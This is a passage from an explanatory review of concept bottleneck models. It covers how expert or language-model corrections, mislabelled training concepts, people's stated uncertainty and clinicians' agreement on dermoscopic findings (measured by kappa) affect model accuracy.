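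In practice, developers do not know which concepts the true rule uses, so Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a second set, made up of the concepts that annotators would list after looking at a limited sample of robots. These annotators would record each of the six foot shapes in their sample separately instead of using the single concept "pointy feet". Forty per cent of the test robots had feet of some other shape. The standard CBM started at 77.6 per cent and reached 85.7 per cent with perfect corrections, still below the black box. With the simulated expert, it never exceeded 81.8 per cent.

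Another version imitates a rare disease. It uses a simpler rule that makes 87.5 per cent of robots Glorps, so a model that always answers "Glorp" scores 87.5 per cent but misses every Drent. Perfect corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 83.9 to 97.3 per cent. The 80 per cent expert raised it to between 89.0 and 90.6 per cent, only slightly better than always answering "Glorp". ProbCBM answered "Glorp" for every robot, and a single correction, even a perfect one, left its accuracy at 87.5 per cent.

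### Equal accuracy, unequal help

The language model also answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but it was far less useful than the simulated expert. Across both concept sets combined, the expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11 per cent. On the rule's own concepts, the language model's corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy from 84.5 per cent to between 83.5 and 83.9 per cent.

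The difference comes from how the errors are distributed across concepts. The expert is right about knees 80 per cent of the time and the language model 50 per cent. To reach 80 per cent overall, the language model must average about 85 per cent on the other six concepts, so it is more accurate than the expert on everything except knees, the one part that the detector cannot recognise. On knees, the language model replaces one chance-level prediction with another.

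Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two sets of answers about knees. With one correction per robot, the language model with the expert's knee answers reached 88.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the expert's 88.6. The expert with the language model's knee answers fell to 84.0 per cent. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

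Average accuracy can therefore be misleading across concepts as well as across cases. A dermatologist who is excellent at identifying pigment networks but weak on streaks adds little to a model with the same strengths and weaknesses, while a colleague who is less accurate overall but reliable on streaks may add more.

The developer can also avoid using the weak concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the label predictor to ignore knees, the CBM became more accurate before any corrections, because it no longer relied on random guesses. But perfect corrections then improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original. A model that relies on a finding only people can see can gain more from corrections, but its accuracy also depends more on the expert being right and having time to make them.

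### When confirming a finding changes the decision

Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to "present" or "absent", to separate the effect of a new value from the effect of overwriting a leaky one. This is like a clinician agreeing with every finding the model shows, in an interface that treats agreement as an intervention.

Nothing changed for the standard CBM on the rule's own concepts, because it already passes 0s and 1s to the label predictor. But for the robots concerned, accuracy fell by 16.4 points for the CEM, 15.3 for ProbCBM and 11.2 for ECBM. With true values, the CEM instead gained 18.0 points, so the benefit of correct answers outweighed the loss from overwriting. Corrections from an expert with a moderate error rate have to offset that loss before they improve accuracy.

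The loss of accuracy is more serious when programs produce the concepts. Annotation is expensive, so developers often use a language model to write the list of concepts, or an image-and-text model called CLIP to label them. On three such concept sets, perfect corrections made almost every model less accurate. With concepts written by a language model, the accuracy of a CBM built for automatic labels fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent when it was given all the true values, to 55.4 when the 80 per cent expert intervened, and to 41.1 when the language model intervened. On the robots concerned, feeding this CBM its own answers lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, as much as feeding it the true values did. The whole loss therefore came from overwriting, and Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the loss to leakage.

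Results were similar on Derm7pt, a collection of real skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians. Intervening with true concept values raised the performance of a CBM trained on the clinicians' annotations from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent. A CBM trained on automatic labels started at 69.7 per cent, fell to 60.0 after up to two true corrections and recovered to 68.8 after all seven, so a clinician could make this model perform worse even when every correction was right.

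### Mislabelled training concepts

People's mistakes can also enter a CBM through its training labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Seonghwan Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) simulated such mistakes in the bird dataset CUB and in AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They reversed each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They also changed species labels at the same rate, but found that reversing the concept labels alone caused nearly the same loss. The table gives their CUB results, in per cent, for independently trained models.

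| Concept labels reversed | Concepts predicted correctly | Species correct, no corrections | Species correct, every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 |

The last column isolates the label predictor, because the photograph no longer affects the decision once every concept has its true value. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, the label predictor is almost unaffected, and most of the errors come from the concept predictions, which an expert can correct. With 40 per cent reversed, the label predictor has learned the wrong associations. Even if an expert corrected all 112 concepts, the model would classify only 53.1 per cent of birds correctly, fewer than the cleanly trained model does without help. The 99.8 per cent at the top is inflated by the majority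 vote used to set CUB's concept values.

Park and colleagues then entered deliberately wrong values for randomly chosen concepts. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few such mistakes, as expected when predictions are weighted sums over many concepts. Models trained on reversed labels lost much more. Bad annotation therefore limits how much an expert's correct interventions can help and increases the harm from wrong ones. This is a problem for medicine, where the annotators and the later users are often the same kind of clinician and have doubts about the same findings.

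The errors also spread unevenly. Although the researchers reversed labels uniformly, about 23 per cent of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, the model predicted the susceptible concepts correctly only 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for the rest. Similar concepts were susceptible each time the researchers repeated the random reversals. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the decision were all susceptible.

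One likely reason is that, for rare concepts, false "present" labels far outnumber true ones. If a feature appears in 5 per cent of photographs, reversing 40 per cent of the labels leaves 3 per cent of photographs correctly marked "present" and 38 per cent wrongly marked so. The few real examples are hard to find among the false ones, and rare features are often the ones that distinguish similar species.

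Joint training hides the effect of mislabelled data on concept predictions. With 40 per cent of labels reversed, a jointly trained model still identified 50.1 per cent of the birds, compared with 4.0 per cent for independent training, but only 57.3 per cent of its concept predictions were right, not far above chance. On AwA2, the jointly trained model identified 81.7 per cent of the animals, and its concept predictions were no better. Someone who judged such a model by its final classifications would trust it, even though its concept predictions were close to useless.

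### Two remedies during training

Park and colleagues propose sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training method, as a remedy. Ordinary training changes a network's weights in the direction that lowers the error. The sharpness-aware version first looks for the small change in the weights that would raise the error most, then computes its update using the changed weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the error, which tend to depend less on individual wrong labels.

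Sharpness-aware training produced modest gains on birds. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, species accuracy without corrections rose from 50.3 to 54.2 per cent, and accuracy on the susceptible concepts from 66.5 to 70.3 per cent. With 40 per cent reversed, species accuracy rose only from 4.0 to 5.0 per cent. With clean labels it rose from 74.3 to 79.0 per cent, a larger gain than at either noise level. The method therefore seems to improve training in general rather than specifically undo mislabelling. Asking the expert about the concepts the model is least sure of made a bigger difference. With 20 per cent of labels reversed and ordinary training, ten such corrections raised species accuracy from 50.3 to 82.0 per cent, and sharpness-aware training added another three points.

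*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CPO, a method adapted from a technique for training language models on comparisons between two answers. CPO assumes only that the recorded label is preferable to the model's current guess, which can be true even when the label is imperfect. At each training step, the program draws a value for the concept at random from the model's prediction, and makes the usual update towards the recorded label only if the drawn value differs from it.

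Let q be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The usual loss pushes the model towards that label with a strength of 1 − q. In CPO a mismatch occurs with probability 1 − q, so the average push is (1 − q)². If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.4, the push is 0.6 under the usual loss and 0.36 under CPO. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort CPO's updates less than those of the usual loss.

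The proof is weaker than it sounds, because CPO also shrinks the training updates from correct labels. If a concept is clearly visible but 20 per cent of its training labels are wrong, the usual loss settles at a probability of 0.80, where the correct and wrong labels balance. By the formula above, CPO settles at 0.67. Both predictions are on the right side of 0.5, but CPO's is less certain. This fits the examples in the paper, where CPO models are often less certain than ordinary ones, especially when something blocks the view of the bird. The lower certainty helps if it shows the expert which concepts to check. However, it would cause errors in a method that combines the model's prediction with the expert's by Bayes' rule, which needs calibrated probabilities.

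CPO did better in experiments than the proof alone would suggest. On the CUB bird dataset, with no noise added to the labels, it raised a jointly trained CBM's score from 75.3 to 80.0 per cent. In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues reversed labels according to the annotators' confidence ratings, changing 10 per cent of those with the highest rating and up to 40 per cent of those with the lowest. The CBM then scored 73.3 per cent with the usual loss and 79.3 per cent with CPO.

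They also tested interventions, correcting the most uncertain concepts first and always using true values. Without added noise, CPO models improved most on birds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. On AwA2, models trained with the usual loss overtook them after roughly 8 to 15 corrections. With reversed training labels, corrections became much less effective in most models trained the usual way. CPO models on birds and faces still responded nearly as well as before, except at the highest noise levels. ProbCBM still did better on AwA2, though from a poorer starting point.

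Joint training can hide poor concept predictions behind accurate classification, and CPO does not solve this problem. When Penaloza and colleagues altered 40 per cent of the labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, the CPO model still identified 78.0 per cent of the birds, although its average AUC for the concepts fell from 0.95 to about 0.70. The model was evidently using information other than the displayed concepts to recognise many birds.

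### What random errors leave out

If a simulated expert errs at random, asking it the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 80 per cent to about 90. But a dermatologist who mistakes fine hairs for streaks will probably make the same mistake on a second look, and a colleague with the same training may make it too.

Consistent mistakes can also do less damage than random ones, at least in training. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fill in the concepts for each bird species. Its answers agreed with the recorded labels only 21.8 per cent of the time, yet a CBM trained on them identified 68.5 per cent of the birds. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random had reduced accuracy to 57.7 per cent. A label predictor can learn a species from a wrong description if the description is always wrong in the same way. This causes problems when an expert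 later enters true values, because the model has learned different meanings for the words. The error rate alone therefore doesn't predict how well the model will perform or how it will respond to corrections.

The simulated expert's accuracy on knees is another generous assumption. It is reasonable if the expert examines the robot itself or a sharper picture, as a clinician with the patient in the room might. An expert who sees only the 32-pixel image would probably do no better than the detector, and the language model's results show how little such an expert would help. Park and colleagues tried less uniform noise in the training labels, including errors within groups of related concepts, and found similar or slightly larger losses. But none of their noise patterns makes errors more common in difficult images, where a person and a model are most likely to both be wrong.

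In all these experiments, a program decides when to intervene and on what. In robotics, *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a pilot study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks. They tended to step in when progress seemed slow, whereas one earlier simulation had assumed that people react to how poor the robot's current action is. The participants' corrections were also suboptimal. The paper cautions that methods tuned on simulated people may not work with real ones. People also adapt to the model they are using. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants intervened less as they became familiar with a CBM, and those with an inaccurate model made more corrections and undid more of them.

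## Experiments with people's stated uncertainty

The simulated experts in the previous section made mistakes but never expressed uncertainty. Collins and colleagues studied uncertainty, first by simulating it and then by collecting it from 89 people who looked at photographs of birds. They tested soft interventions on jointly trained CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs).

In most of the experiments, the program chose the next concept at random. A second rule, called Skyline, tried the person's recorded answer for every remaining concept and picked the concept whose answer gave the correct label the highest probability. Nobody could use Skyline in practice, because it needs the correct label in advance, but it shows roughly how much a well-chosen correction could achieve.

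### Simulated doubt about digits and X-rays

The first task, UMNIST, uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example consists of ten small images of a 0 or a 1, and the model has to count the ones. Each image has one concept, which records whether the digit is a 1. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of uncertainty. The program draws the concept value at random between 0 and δ for a 0, and between 1 − δ and 1 for a 1. It also blends each image with one of the opposite digit in the same proportion, so a concept value of 0.3 comes with an image that is 70 per cent zero and 30 per cent one.

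Models trained on labels without uncertainty performed poorly with these values. Collins and colleagues report that even low levels of uncertainty significantly reduced the benefit of interventions for both CBMs and CEMs, and that CEMs lost accuracy sharply at δ = 0.6. They present the results as curves and heat maps without a table of accuracies, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

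The simulated person in this task expresses uncertainty but is never wrong as long as δ is at most 0.5. Every value for a 0 then lies below one half and every value for a 1 lies above it, so rounding would recover the truth. The models lose accuracy because they have not learned to interpret uncertain values. Suppose eight of the ten digits are ones and δ is 0.4. The values for the ones average 0.8 and those for the zeros 0.2, so all ten add up to about 6.8. A label predictor that roughly sums its inputs will predict seven instead of eight. Errors appear above 0.5; at δ = 0.6, one value in six falls on the wrong side of one half, and at δ = 1 the values carry no information about the digits.

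The blended images make the CEM results harder to interpret. When a person replaces all ten concepts in a CBM, the images no longer affect the prediction, so any remaining loss comes from the numbers the person entered. A CEM still computes its concept vectors from the blended images, so some of its loss may come from the images.

Training on uncertain labels restored much of the benefit. Collins and colleagues trained CEMs at different levels of δ and tested them after a person had intervened on half of the concepts. When δ was 0.4 or 0.6 at test time, models trained at 0.2 or 0.4 did better than models trained on certain labels. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, and the researchers describe a "sweet spot" between the extremes. This is plausible because a label predictor trained with moderate uncertainty can learn that 0.3 still means zero, but it can learn nothing from labels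 drawn at δ = 1.

In another version of the task, the researchers gave the models only half of the concepts. Interventions then lowered the accuracy of CBMs, and uncertainty lowered it further. Uncertainty also hurt CEMs, but less, so most of the later experiments use them.

The second simulation used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels. The model predicted the label "No Finding" from the other 13. Simulated doubt again reduced the benefit of interventions, and training with it again helped. The experiment is less like clinical practice than its medical setting suggests. "No Finding" largely means that the other findings are absent, so the task resembles a logical check more than a diagnosis. The simulation also applies the same level of doubt to every finding, whereas a radiologist may be sure about a fracture and unsure about a faint shadow in the same image.

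### Choosing a number for "probably"

The bird dataset CUB already recorded people's uncertainty. Its crowdworkers had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and could also mark a part of the bird as not visible. Most researchers discard these marks. Collins and colleagues used them for interventions, but a CEM needs probabilities, so they had to choose a number for each word. If they read "probably" as 0.7, then "blue wing, probably" becomes a 0.7 probability that the wing is blue. They tried several readings of the same answers and found that the choice could dramatically change the accuracy of the model's decisions.

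A single word of confidence for a whole group of concepts is also ambiguous about which values the annotator considers possible. CUB's attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour or beak shape, and each group has several possible values. Suppose an annotator marks a beak as dagger-shaped and adds "probably". She may be certain that it isn't rounded and hesitate only between "dagger" and "pointed". Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty, and suggest 70 per cent for dagger, 30 per cent for pointed and zero for rounded. Broad uncertainty covers every value in the group, so the program enters 0.7 for dagger and 0.3 for each of the others, including the shapes she has ruled out. If the list has nine shapes, the entries add up to 3.1, although the bird's beak has only one shape.

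Assuming broad uncertainty could make interventions much less useful, probably because, as the researchers suggest, it made annotators appear less confident than they were. Assuming narrow uncertainty fits the example better, but the recorded answer does not show which alternative the annotator had in mind.

A third choice is whose uncertainty to use. The researchers compared each annotator's own answers with an average over all annotators and all birds of a species, and the averages gave markedly higher accuracy. But these averages, like Koh and colleagues' majority vote, partly reveal the species, so the result does not show that a clinic should pool its clinicians' opinions. Training on the averages is less problematic, because training data include the species anyway. CEMs trained on averages with a moderate level of uncertainty also performed better when given individuals' broad uncertainty,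 the hardest of the coarse cases.

The need to invent a number for each certainty word arises partly because some models require numerical input. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh, 2026) gave the words themselves to language models. The models received a list of the attributes that a CUB annotator had marked as present and, without the photograph, chose among seven, eight or nine species. Adding "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each attribute raised the macro F1 of all three models in every setting, by 1.95 to 7.84 percentage points. For models that also received the photograph, the change ranged from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.07.

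A control experiment on photographs of places supports the view that the match between evidence and certainty matters. An image-and-text model supplied the attributes and a score for each one. The language models did 14.0 to 19.5 points worse when the same scores were assigned to the wrong attributes. Chatterjee and colleagues did not repeat this control with people's words for certainty, such as "definitely". Those words helped the models weigh one attribute against another, but the annotators' certainty was little better than chance, if at all, at predicting whether the final answer about a bird was right.

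Annotators' stated certainty is also a weaker guide to accuracy than one might expect. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' answers for individual photographs with the species-level labels that most CBMs use. The two matched for about 82 per cent of all answers and about 84 per cent of those marked "definitely". Since "definitely" answers make up roughly 55 per cent of the total, the less certain answers must match about 80 per cent of the time, a gap of only about four points. Raw agreement hides some of the difference, however, because most attributes are absent from most birds and the two sources will often agree on that.

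Less certain answers can be worth keeping. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the annotators' answers alone. Accuracy was 37.5 per cent with all the answers and 25.3 per cent with only those marked "definitely".

### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic to collect probabilities directly, so that they would not have to guess what people meant. A participant sees a photograph, a concept group and all its possible values. They select the values they find plausible and drag a bar for each one to show how likely it is. Unselected values count as zero, so participants don't have to rate every colour in a long list.

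To build a dataset called CUB-S, the researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person annotated all 28 concept groups for two photographs, for a total of 4,984 annotations. The researchers chose about half of the photographs from those that several trained CBMs and CEMs had all misclassified, because they wanted cases where a person's help might matter. Participants earned 9 dollars an hour. The researchers advertised a bonus for quality, up to 10 dollars an hour, and paid it to everyone.

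The answers contain information that a single word cannot express. For a tail that was hard to classify, one participant divided 100 points sensibly among several shapes. Nearly all participants treated eye colour as easy, with totals close to 100, but their totals for the colour of the upperparts varied widely. Some people gave a group more than 100 points in total. This can be reasonable for colours, since a bird may be both black and white, but for shapes it suggests overconfidence or a misunderstanding of the scale.

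The interface also affected the answers. The most common values were 0 and 100, followed by a peak at 50, where the bar started. A recorded 50 may therefore mean that the participant thought the chances were even or that they did not move the bar. A clinical system with a similar slider would collect the same ambiguous values, and a label predictor would process every 50 as an even chance.

People also disagreed about the same photograph, particularly on wing shape and wing pattern. Participants assigned a substantial share of their probability to attributes outside the usual 112, so those judgements never reached the model.

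### How well calibrated the participants were

Collins and colleagues measured each participant's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts a person's statements into bins by stated probability. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of statements that turned out to be true, and then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

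where n_b is the number of statements in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated person scores zero.

Most participants had a low calibration error, and a few were very poorly calibrated. The researchers point out that the low scores are partly an effect of easy zeros. Almost no birds are purple, for example, so a participant who leaves purple unselected is credited with a zero that is almost always correct. Suppose a participant makes 100 statements. In 80 of them the participant gives a concept a probability of zero, but two of those concepts are present, a gap of 0.025. In the other 20 the participant gives a probability of 90 per cent, but only 12 of those concepts are present, a gap of 0.30. The overall error is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08, which is low even though the participant's "90 per cent" statements are right only 60 per cent of the time. The larger gap matters more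 for interventions, because people will mostly be asked about concepts that are in real doubt.

Across all participants, people consistently understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. Values they gave little or no chance were present more often than they had said, and values they were almost sure of were present less often. The researchers suggest that participants saved effort by selecting only a few of the possible values and by rounding a high probability up to 100.

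The real participants gave values too close to the ends, unlike the simulated person in UMNIST, who was usually right but gave values too close to the middle. Training a model to read 0.7 as "present" therefore suits the simulation but doesn't help when a participant says 100 and is wrong. The researchers note that some of these errors are predictable and that a model could in principle learn to correct them. However, CUB-S offers little data for correcting individuals, because each person saw two photographs and their measured calibration depends heavily on which two birds those were.

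A further difficulty is that Collins and colleagues decided which statements were true using the original CUB annotations averaged over all birds of the species. They call this a suitable approximation but stress that it is not definitive ground truth. If the males of a species are red and most of the photographs show brown females, a participant who correctly gives 100 per cent to red for a male will count as overconfident. Saralajew and colleagues show that such cases could be common. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements between annotators and species-level labels, the annotator had seen an attribute that the species label lists as absent. Their audit also found mistakes, including body and tail attributes recorded for a photograph that shows only the head. Each original photograph had a single annotator, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether a given disagreement reflects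 a real difference between birds or a mistake. The participants' overconfidence is probably real, since Collins and colleagues found errors when they checked annotations by hand, but its size is uncertain.

### Which uncertain answers helped

The researchers then entered the CUB-S answers into CEMs trained on certain or uncertain labels. All the models performed poorly with these answers. When Skyline chose the concepts, accuracy rose quickly at first, which shows that some of the participants' answers were useful. It then fell as Skyline worked through the remaining concepts. The answers that Skyline tended to leave until last included those about the colour of the upperparts, the group where participants' totals varied widely. Training on uncertain labels reduced this loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it, and changed which concepts were most useful to ask about.

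In *How sure is sure?*, its account of the study, the University of Cambridge reports that performance fell rapidly "when machines were replaced with humans". Uncertainty may not be the only cause. The participants were unsure, but they also made mistakes and described the individual bird, whereas the models had learned from labels for the species.

The last of these may explain a good deal. If an individual annotator's answers differ from the species labels about 18 per cent of the time, about 20 of the 112 answers for a bird will differ. The classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained on such answers named 37.5 per cent of the birds correctly, while widely used CBMs and CEMs reach more than 70 per cent from the photograph. A strict CBM that received every concept from an individual annotator would therefore probably become less accurate, even if the annotator were careful and certain.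 Accuracy could be higher than 37.5 per cent, because the annotations are noisy and CUB-S participants gave richer answers, but some of the loss would remain even if participants had no doubts.

Skyline's early gains also depend on asking about the right concepts. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) collected people's choices of concepts for 900 CUB photographs. Participants differed in their preferences and struggled to identify the concepts that were most informative in theory.

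CUB-S has other limits as evidence about experts. Its participants were crowdworkers, and ornithologists might have fewer doubts or express them better. The photographs were chosen for difficulty, so the participants probably did worse than they would on ordinary ones, but a clinic would also tend to ask for help with difficult cases. The participants never saw a model's prediction or learned how their answers affected it. They filled in all 28 groups, and a program inserted the answers afterwards. In a live setting, a person would choose what to correct, might copy the model's value when in doubt, and could reconsider after seeing the new decision.

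Later studies with live interaction have not filled this gap for uncertainty about features hidden from view. One experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs in which all relevant parts of the bird were clearly visible. This sensibly avoided labels that nobody could check, but it also removed the clearest cases of aleatoric uncertainty.

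*The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, returns to these models and reaches much the same view. Training on soft labels can make them more robust, but a "core gap" remains in how well they use people's feedback. The thesis also describes a trade-off between questions that try to capture too many alternatives, which can weaken what a model learns from the answers, and coarse questions, which leave the system brittle.

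### Is false certainty worse than miscalibrated doubt?

Collins and colleagues argue for asking people for probabilities even if some are poorly calibrated. Others are well calibrated, and forcing someone to sound certain may be worse than accepting an imperfect expression of doubt, especially when part of the image is hidden. They present this as an argument rather than a result. One could test it directly by entering the same people's answers twice, once as stated and once rounded to 0 or 1.

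A short calculation shows when the argument holds for a single concept. Let q be the true chance that the concept is present, given what the person can see, and s the number they enter. The expected squared error of the entry is

(s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same whatever the person enters, so the best entry is the one closest to q. Suppose q is 0.7. A person forced to answer "present" enters 1, which is 0.3 away. An overconfident 0.9 is closer, and so is any other number between 0.4 and 1. If q is 0.95, an underconfident 0.7 is 0.25 away, while a forced 1 is only 0.05 away and so does less harm.

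By this measure, an overconfident probability is therefore always at least as good as forced certainty, because it lies between the true probability and the 0 or 1 that forced certainty gives. The CUB-S participants mostly erred toward overconfidence, which supports the researchers' argument. An underconfident probability can be worse than forced certainty. UMNIST with δ up to 0.5 is an extreme case, because the simulated person is always right and forcing certainty would remove the errors entirely.

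The calculation covers concept values, but the model's decision may respond differently, because entering a probability is not the same as averaging over the possible cases. Park's comparison, described earlier, comes closest to testing this directly. It compared plain 0s and 1s with probabilities that match a simulated user's error rate. When 10 per cent of answers were wrong, using probabilities helped an ordinary CBM on everyday photographs and hurt it on birds. The pattern was the same at 20 per cent, where average accuracy rose from 66.6 to 74.6 per cent on the photographs and fell from 83.0 to 75.5 per cent on the birds.

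A stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, gave mixed results on the birds. Using calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers lowered its average accuracy from 94.2 to 91.1 per cent when 10 per cent of answers were wrong, but raised it from 82.7 to 84.0 per cent when 20 per cent were. On the photographs, the probabilities helped at both error rates. Only Park's own model benefited in all four settings. So with existing models, false certainty is sometimes the better input, even when the alternative is perfectly calibrated. The fault lies in how the models use probabilities, so these results don't suggest that clinicians should hide their doubts.

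CheXpert provides a small piece of evidence on the other side. About 5 per cent of its labels are tagged "uncertain". When Collins and colleagues entered 0 for these findings, as if the radiologist had ruled them out, interventions helped less than when they entered a value above zero. The higher value probably helped because it let the model distinguish a possible finding from an absent one. But the tags come from a program that reads radiology reports, and it isn't clear whether the uncertainty is the radiologist's or the program's.

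Stating doubt can also help when the model stores it separately from the concept probabilities. *ReCBM* (2026) presents a CBM that keeps an uncertainty value next to each probability. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made some confident predictions wrong and some doubtful ones right, then corrected only the uncertainty values. Performance on both concepts and decisions improved as they corrected more of these values. The simulated person knew exactly which predictions were wrong, so this experiment also makes the oracle assumption, but for uncertainty values rather than concept values.

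When a feature is hidden, people could choose not to intervene instead of being forced to state certainty or doubt. Suppose a photograph hides a crow's tail, and the model gives a black tail a probability of 0.95 because the rest of the bird is black. A person who cannot see the tail might honestly enter 0.5. That replaces the model's estimate, although under Bayes' rule an answer that contains no information should leave the estimate unchanged. CUB's original "not visible" option recorded this better than a probability does. In a clinic, a "cannot assess" button would let the clinician be honest without erasing the model's inference. That inference may still be unreliable, so the clinician should be able to see that nobody has checked the finding.

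Models may also be able to learn which questions people cannot answer. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, used restaurant reviews in which annotators had marked 52.2 per cent of the concept labels as "unknown", for example because a review did not mention the noise. Their model has five concept predictors, whose disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, and an extra output, trained on disagreement among annotators, that estimates aleatoric uncertainty. In one version of the model, this output's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.30 for the uncertainty of a standard CBM. Some advantage was expected, because only the new model had trained on annotators' disagreement. But the result shows that much of people's doubt was predictable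 from the text, so a system could avoid asking for a value that the input does not contain.

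## How far clinicians agree on the findings a model asks about

The people who stated their doubts about birds were crowdworkers. Clinicians train for years on the findings that medical CBMs use, so they might come closer to the perfect expert. Researchers usually test this by showing several clinicians the same images and comparing their answers. When two clinicians disagree about whether a finding is present, one of them is wrong or the finding has no clear definition. Agreement does not prove accuracy, though, because clinicians can share a mistake.

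### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two readers who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two readers, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own number of "present" answers but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two readers. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate.

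Suppose two dermatologists judge 100 moles for streaks. Both answer "present" for 30 and "absent" for 45, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. One answered "present" for 40 moles in total and the other for 45. By chance they would agree on "present" for 0.40 × 0.45 = 18 per cent of the moles and on "absent" for 0.60 × 0.55 = 33 per cent, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49.

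Now suppose the finding is rare. Each dermatologist marks it in 5 of the 100 moles, and they both mark it in only one. They agree on 92 moles, but p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. In 91 of those 92 moles, they agree that the finding is absent. When one dermatologist marks the finding, the other also marks it only one time in five.

Real studies also show high agreement with low kappa. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, two readers agreed on 96.57 per cent of images when judging abnormalities of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Chance alone would have produced 95.15 per cent agreement, so kappa was 0.30. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, readers of 2,716 children's chest X-rays agreed about image quality 96.0 per cent of the time, with a kappa of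 0.15.

Kappa can also understate how well readers agree when nearly every case has the finding. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked 20 experts to mark 31 features in 248 images of moles, with five experts per image. An expert had submitted each image as a clear example of one feature. For shiny white streaks, the readers agreed 90 per cent of the time, but kappa was −0.05. These figures are consistent with readers answering "present" 95 per cent of the time, in which case chance agreement would be 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90. Gwet's AC, an alternative to kappa, would estimate chance agreement as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and give 0.89. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of the finding.

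### Features of moles

The melanoma example used streaks, a blue-white veil and an atypical pigment network. Three studies measured agreement on all of these findings in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) collected judgements on 477 moles from 130 online participants, nearly all of whom used dermoscopy regularly. It reports an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 images. The last two columns come from the clear examples that Liopyris and colleagues collected.

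| Feature | 130 online readers, ICC | Five observers, Fleiss' kappa | Experts on clear examples, raw agreement | Experts on clear examples, Gwet's AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 0.21 | 0.45 | 54–76% (three kinds) | 0.22–0.68 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.34 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.76 |
| Atypical network | 0.21 | 0.42 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Shiny white streaks | 0.16 | 0.55 | 90% | 0.89 |

The columns use different statistics, so they cannot be compared directly, but agreement on the three example concepts is at best moderate outside the hand-picked images.

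Raw agreement also gives a rough idea of the error rate. If two readers each err independently at rate e, they agree on a share (1 − e)² + e² of cases. Agreement of 80 per cent then implies that each is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent implies about 18 per cent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rates are higher.

By this formula, the expert simulated in *Measuring What Matters*, who is right 80 per cent of the time, would agree with an equally accurate colleague on 68 per cent of cases. Liopyris and colleagues found lower agreement than that for 17 of their 31 features, so the simulated expert's error rate may be too low for many dermoscopic concepts. But these readers had to check each image for all 31 features, and a dermatologist asked about only one might do better.

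### Chest X-rays and CT scans

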